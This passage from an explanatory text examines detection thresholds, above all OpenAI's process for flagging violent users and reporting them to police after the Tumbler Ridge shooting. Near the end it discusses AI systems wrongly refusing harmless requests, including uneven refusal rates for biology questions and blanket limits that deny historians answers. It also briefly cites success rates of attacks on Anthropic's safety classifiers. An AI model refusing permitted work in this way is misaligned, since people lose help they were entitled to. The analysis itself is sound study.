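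A better method for accusations is to cap the false alarm rate for each group and then find as many true cases as possible within that cap. Turnitin's limit of 1% is a cap of this kind, but it applies to all students together and could hide a much higher rate among non-native speakers. The method has the same weakness as a hospital's sensitivity target, because whoever sets the cap may not know how many true cases it will miss. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false alarm rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% and lost fewer than two in every 100 correct matches, but the police would have to repeat the comparison on real search pictures. They could also use a different threshold for each ethnic group, which would keep more true matches, but the software or an officer would then have to classify suspects by race before searching.

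Image quality and database size affect a face-matching threshold as much as patient mix affects a sepsis threshold, so a laboratory test can't replace a local one. A count of searches that return a possible match is as uninformative as a count of sepsis alerts, because neither separates true matches or alerts from false ones.

People who check alerts can also trust them too much. Nurses and doctors often dismiss alerts, but a police officer with an unsolved burglary wants a suspect, and a teacher who already distrusts an essay may welcome a high AI score. For these users, too much trust may be a greater danger than alert fatigue, and sending fewer alerts would not fix it.

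Errors are also harder to identify afterwards than with sepsis alerts. A university may never learn who wrote an essay, because a student's denial is hard to prove or disprove. If a disciplinary panel relies on the detector's score to find a student guilty, the verdict will seem to confirm the score. A sepsis alert can also seem to confirm itself, but the patient doesn't have to argue against it as an accused student does.

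Secrecy is easier to justify in some of these cases than it is for sepsis alerts. A student who can see the detector's score can rewrite an AI essay until it passes, and spammers can do much the same with a moderation system. A burglar gains almost nothing from learning that the police use a threshold of 0.80 rather than 0.85, because a mask can defeat face matching at either setting. None of these concerns justifies withholding error rates. A person whom the police arrest or a university charges after a flag should be able to see the score, the threshold and the share of similar flags that turned out to be wrong.

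## When AI companies flag their own users

Someone who types a violent message to a chatbot may be planning an attack, writing a thriller or venting about a flatmate. AI companies use software to identify the few who are dangerous. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a flag can lead to a report to the police, and the company sets every threshold in that process.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company detects and handles possible rule-breaking. Software scans what users write and do, using classifiers (models that score how likely something is to break a rule), blocklists and other tools. Trained staff then review the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on. Investigators examine a small share of cases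 in more depth, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Flagging a user, banning them and reporting them to the police need separate thresholds because a false alarm does different harm at each step. A wrong flag from the classifier means a stranger reads someone's private messages. A wrong ban takes away a user's account, and a wrong report can bring armed officers to the user's home. It makes sense to accept weak evidence for a flag but require strong evidence for a report.

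Reviewers have to apply a threshold written in words rather than a numerical one like a classifier's, and two careful people can disagree about what counts as "credible". Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI's statement mentions no appeal against a police report, and a user may not hear about the report until the police arrive.

OpenAI is now adding milder steps. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the person's account if this happens several times. Mistakes at these steps do less damage, so their thresholds can be lower.

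Teenagers will get stricter limits on weapons information even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI uses software to predict which users are under 18, and this prediction requires another threshold. Adults misclassified as teenagers have to confirm their age through an outside company, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happens.

### A thousand threats among a billion users

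All the figures in this example are invented. A chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom make real threats of violence over a year. The company's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It therefore flags 900 of those 1,000 people, along with about a million harmless users.

That is over 1,100 false flags for each true one. The classifier is far more specific than any of the sepsis models, but real threats are much rarer than sepsis.

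Human review can remove most of the false flags. Suppose reviewers send investigators 90% of the real threats they see and 1% of the harmless cases, and investigators report 80% of the real threats and 2% of the harmless cases they receive.

| After this step | Real threats left | Harmless users left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Reviewers | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
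| Investigators (reported to police) | 648 | 200 | 76% |

About three in four police reports are now correct, but the company has missed 352 of the 1,000 real threats. The classifier missed 100 of them, the reviewers 90 and the investigators 162. Most of the misses happened after the software had correctly flagged the threat, so a better classifier would not have prevented them.

The example assumes that mistakes at the three steps are independent. In practice, a reviewer would probably also dismiss a vague threat that barely reaches the classifier's threshold, so the company could miss more threats than the example suggests.

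At five minutes per case, a million flags would take about 83,000 hours to review, or roughly 42 people working full time for a year. A large company could afford that. But each user is scored only once in this example, and a classifier may score every message. If users send two billion harmless messages a day and the classifier's specificity per message is also 99.9%, it will raise two million false flags a day. The company would then need about 21,000 reviewers, and alert fatigue would be a serious risk. It could raise the threshold to a level its staff can handle, as a hospital does with an alert budget, but it would then miss more threats.

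OpenAI's reviewers already seem short of time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to review. If nobody reads a flagged chat until after an attack, the company has missed the threat, however high the chat scored. People can also review only a small share of what AI agents do. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that some staff worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

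### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it judged that the messages fell short of a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm.

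At that point OpenAI had said little publicly about such reports. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* relays an article by the news site Futurism, which found the practice mentioned midway through a long OpenAI blog post about mental health that August.

On 10 February 2026, the person behind the banned account shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the earlier ban, and OpenAI confirmed it.

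The classifier had flagged the account, and reviewers had found the messages serious enough for a ban. The miss came at the last threshold, when employees who had discussed the same messages disagreed about whether to tell the police.

The word "imminent" also matters because it works like the time window for a sepsis alert. The shooting happened eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had known the date in advance might not have called the attack imminent. A test of imminence suits the police, who can act more easily on an immediate threat than on one months away, but it excludes dangerous people who do not plan to act soon.

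On 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers questioned OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa, O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) said that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible some months earlier, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. A user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. O'Leary also promised to reassess the automated systems' thresholds from time to time.

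The statement about the account is believable, but any test can be loosened until it catches one particular past case. The minister also needed to know how many other users the looser test would refer to the police, and how many of those are harmless. The letter gives no estimate of either. This is like a hospital announcing after a death that its new threshold would have flagged that patient, without saying how many more alerts the nurses will get.

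The date of the change also matters, because if OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting, it could have applied the new ones to accounts it had recently banned. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review again every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). That was reasonable because, although a hospital can't go back and treat last year's patients, a person whom a company decided not to report last summer may still be dangerous.

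Politicians and academics also questioned whether a company should set this threshold at all. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police and called OpenAI's changes "cold comfort" to the people affected, as The Logic reported. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged the government to bring chatbots under its planned online harms law immediately.

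OpenAI kept both "imminent" and "credible" in its April statement, published two months after the letter, so it appears to have relaxed its evidence requirements more than the standard itself. A user can now meet the test without naming a date, but someone still has to judge that the danger is imminent.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. The province's claims are allegations, which do not by themselves establish that OpenAI was legally at fault or that a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the ban and the decision not to tell the police.

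### What 200 police reports reveal

In a post on 30 October 2026, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, covering the second half of 2026, is due in early 2027.

The post gave no figure for any earlier quarter. The closest available figure is from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. At over 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make more than 800 referrals a year, more than 26 times the top of that range. The Journal also reported that some employees wanted to refer more cases, while the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy.

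An increase that large suggests that OpenAI lowered its threshold, as it said it had. But referrals could also have risen because it gained users, improved its classifier or hired more reviewers, none of which changes how strong the evidence must be.

The count also can't show whether the threshold is a good one. Suppose two companies each make 200 referrals. The first correctly identifies 150 dangerous people and misses 50. The second identifies 20 and misses 500. Both would publish the same total, though the first has a PPV of 75% and the second only 10%. Nobody can tell how selective a company was without the number of cases reviewed. Its 200 referrals would be one in ten if staff read 2,000 conversations, but one in 10,000 if they read two million.

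Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI also did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI gave no count of chats ended or accounts banned or paused, so the thresholds for those steps are as hard to judge as the threshold for referral.

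OpenAI did say that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and it linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI informed the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

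Investigators would want those replies, because a threat can look quite different if the chatbot was helping to write a story. The man was detained, but it isn't clear from Rijo's account whether this report was a true alert or a false one.

*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a clearer example, also from Florida. A 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and noted the places she often went. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and the local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought, so even here nobody can be sure that he would have attacked her. A report that leads to an arrest or to treatment may prevent the violence that would have proved it right, just as early treatment after a sepsis alert may prevent the sepsis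 that would have confirmed the alert.

Two or three striking cases can show that some of the 200 reports are justified, but not what share, especially when the company picks the examples.

OpenAI already publishes other counts on its *Trust & transparency* page. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. In the same six months it sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, roughly 300 times the rate at which it reported possible violence to the police. The gap makes sense, because an illegal image already exists and software can often match it to a known file, whereas reporting possible violence means predicting what somebody will do.

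The Community Safety Report could fill many of the gaps. O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI would work with Canada on transparency about police reports, and the October post promises "relevant data". But OpenAI has not listed the measures it will publish, and it faces no equivalent of the disclosure rules for some medical software. At a minimum, the report would need to give the number of accounts flagged, reviewed, banned and referred to the police, and what the police concluded about the referrals. Publishing this information would not help a dangerous user escape notice, although publishing the classifier's exact rules might.

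Misses are harder to count. In the invented example, the classifier leaves 100 real threats among 999 million unflagged users, so an auditor would have to read about ten million accounts to find one. But of the 9,962 cases the investigators dismissed, 162 were real threats, or about one in 61, so an auditor who reread 600 dismissed cases at random could expect to find about ten. OpenAI could commission an audit like this every six months to estimate how many threats the final threshold misses, which the count of referrals doesn't show. The audit would cover the kind of decision that went wrong in June 2025.

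### The privacy case against a lower threshold

After Tumbler Ridge, experts urged caution about a new law, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. An opinion piece summarised on the website thegentlelight argues that wider compulsory reporting could undermine privacy and expand surveillance by companies. Its author would prefer that Canada require openness and consistent standards from AI companies rather than lowering the threshold for reporting.

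Users lose some of their privacy well before any police report, when reviewers read their messages. One worker in the Pulitzer Center's article used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. In the invented example, reviewers read the messages of a million harmless people to find 900 dangerous ones, and lowering the classifier's threshold would expose more people's messages. Most of the harmless people will never know their messages were read, which makes the intrusion less upsetting but also means they can't object.

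A lower threshold may also change what people write. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have suggested a crisis line, or may move to an unmonitored service. The company could then miss more threats. Nobody knows how often this happens, so it is a reason for care but does not prove that a lower threshold would cause more threats to be missed.

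The most obvious harm comes from mistaken police visits. Officers who believe they are meeting a would-be killer may arrive armed. Someone in a mental health crisis may panic, and such encounters occasionally end in death. Even a calm visit can frighten a family, leave a police record or lead to someone losing their job. The people most at risk of a mistaken report probably include novelists, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers who make bad jokes.

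Suppose the invented company's investigators loosen their test and report 95% of the real threats they see instead of 80%, and 10% of the harmless cases instead of 2%. They would report about 122 more real threats and 800 more harmless people, or six to seven extra mistaken reports for each extra correct one.

The choice is harder than the risk of a massacre may make it seem, because most people who make real threats never carry them out, and the police can't always stop those who would. If one in 50 of the extra threats would have led to an attack, and the police prevented half of those attacks, the company would need about 100 extra correct reports to prevent one attack. It would also make around 660 mistaken reports. If the police prevented only one attack in ten, there would be nearly 3,300 mistaken reports for each attack prevented.

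Many people would still accept 660 frightening visits to save several lives, and fewer would accept 3,300. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which figure is closer for OpenAI's threshold, and OpenAI may not know either unless the police tell it what they found. A government would need those findings before setting the threshold by law.

Police forces could also make the threshold easier to choose by responding more gently. A phone call or a visit with a mental health nurse does less harm to an innocent person than an armed raid, so it can justify a lower threshold. But the response depends on the local police, and OpenAI reports users to forces with very different habits and resources.

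### Refusing a request instead of reporting a person

AI companies also run classifiers that block dangerous requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon. A false alarm denies a harmless user an answer, but the user sees the refusal at once and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. These classifiers can therefore act on much weaker evidence than a report to the police requires.

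Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures for both kinds of error. An early prototype of its classifiers held up well against people who tried to trick it but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In early 2025 Anthropic described a version that cut the success rate of attacks in an automated test from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A year later it reported that a redesigned system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. Both results are older than the models on sale in December 2026, whose rates may differ.

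A service that wrongly refuses one in 2,000 harmless requests, and handles a billion of them a day, would wrongly refuse 500,000 a day. Most users would hardly notice, since a person who asks ten questions a day would get a wrong refusal about once every seven months. But the refusals are not spread evenly. If one harmless request in 100 is about biology or chemistry, and all the wrong refusals fall on those, the rate for them is 5%, and a microbiologist who asks ten such questions a day would get a wrong refusal every other day. A company that publishes only the average hides this difference, just as an average over all British police searches would hide the false matches for Black women.

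Companies can also avoid judging the user by refusing everybody. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI's new limits on information about past mass attacks apply regardless of a user's age. According to Bot Mutiny, they also apply whatever the reason for asking, so ChatGPT will withhold the same details from a historian, a journalist and a would-be attacker. OpenAI has no threshold to set for such users, but it has still made a trade-off, because it accepted in advance that historians would get poorer answers, which are false alarms.
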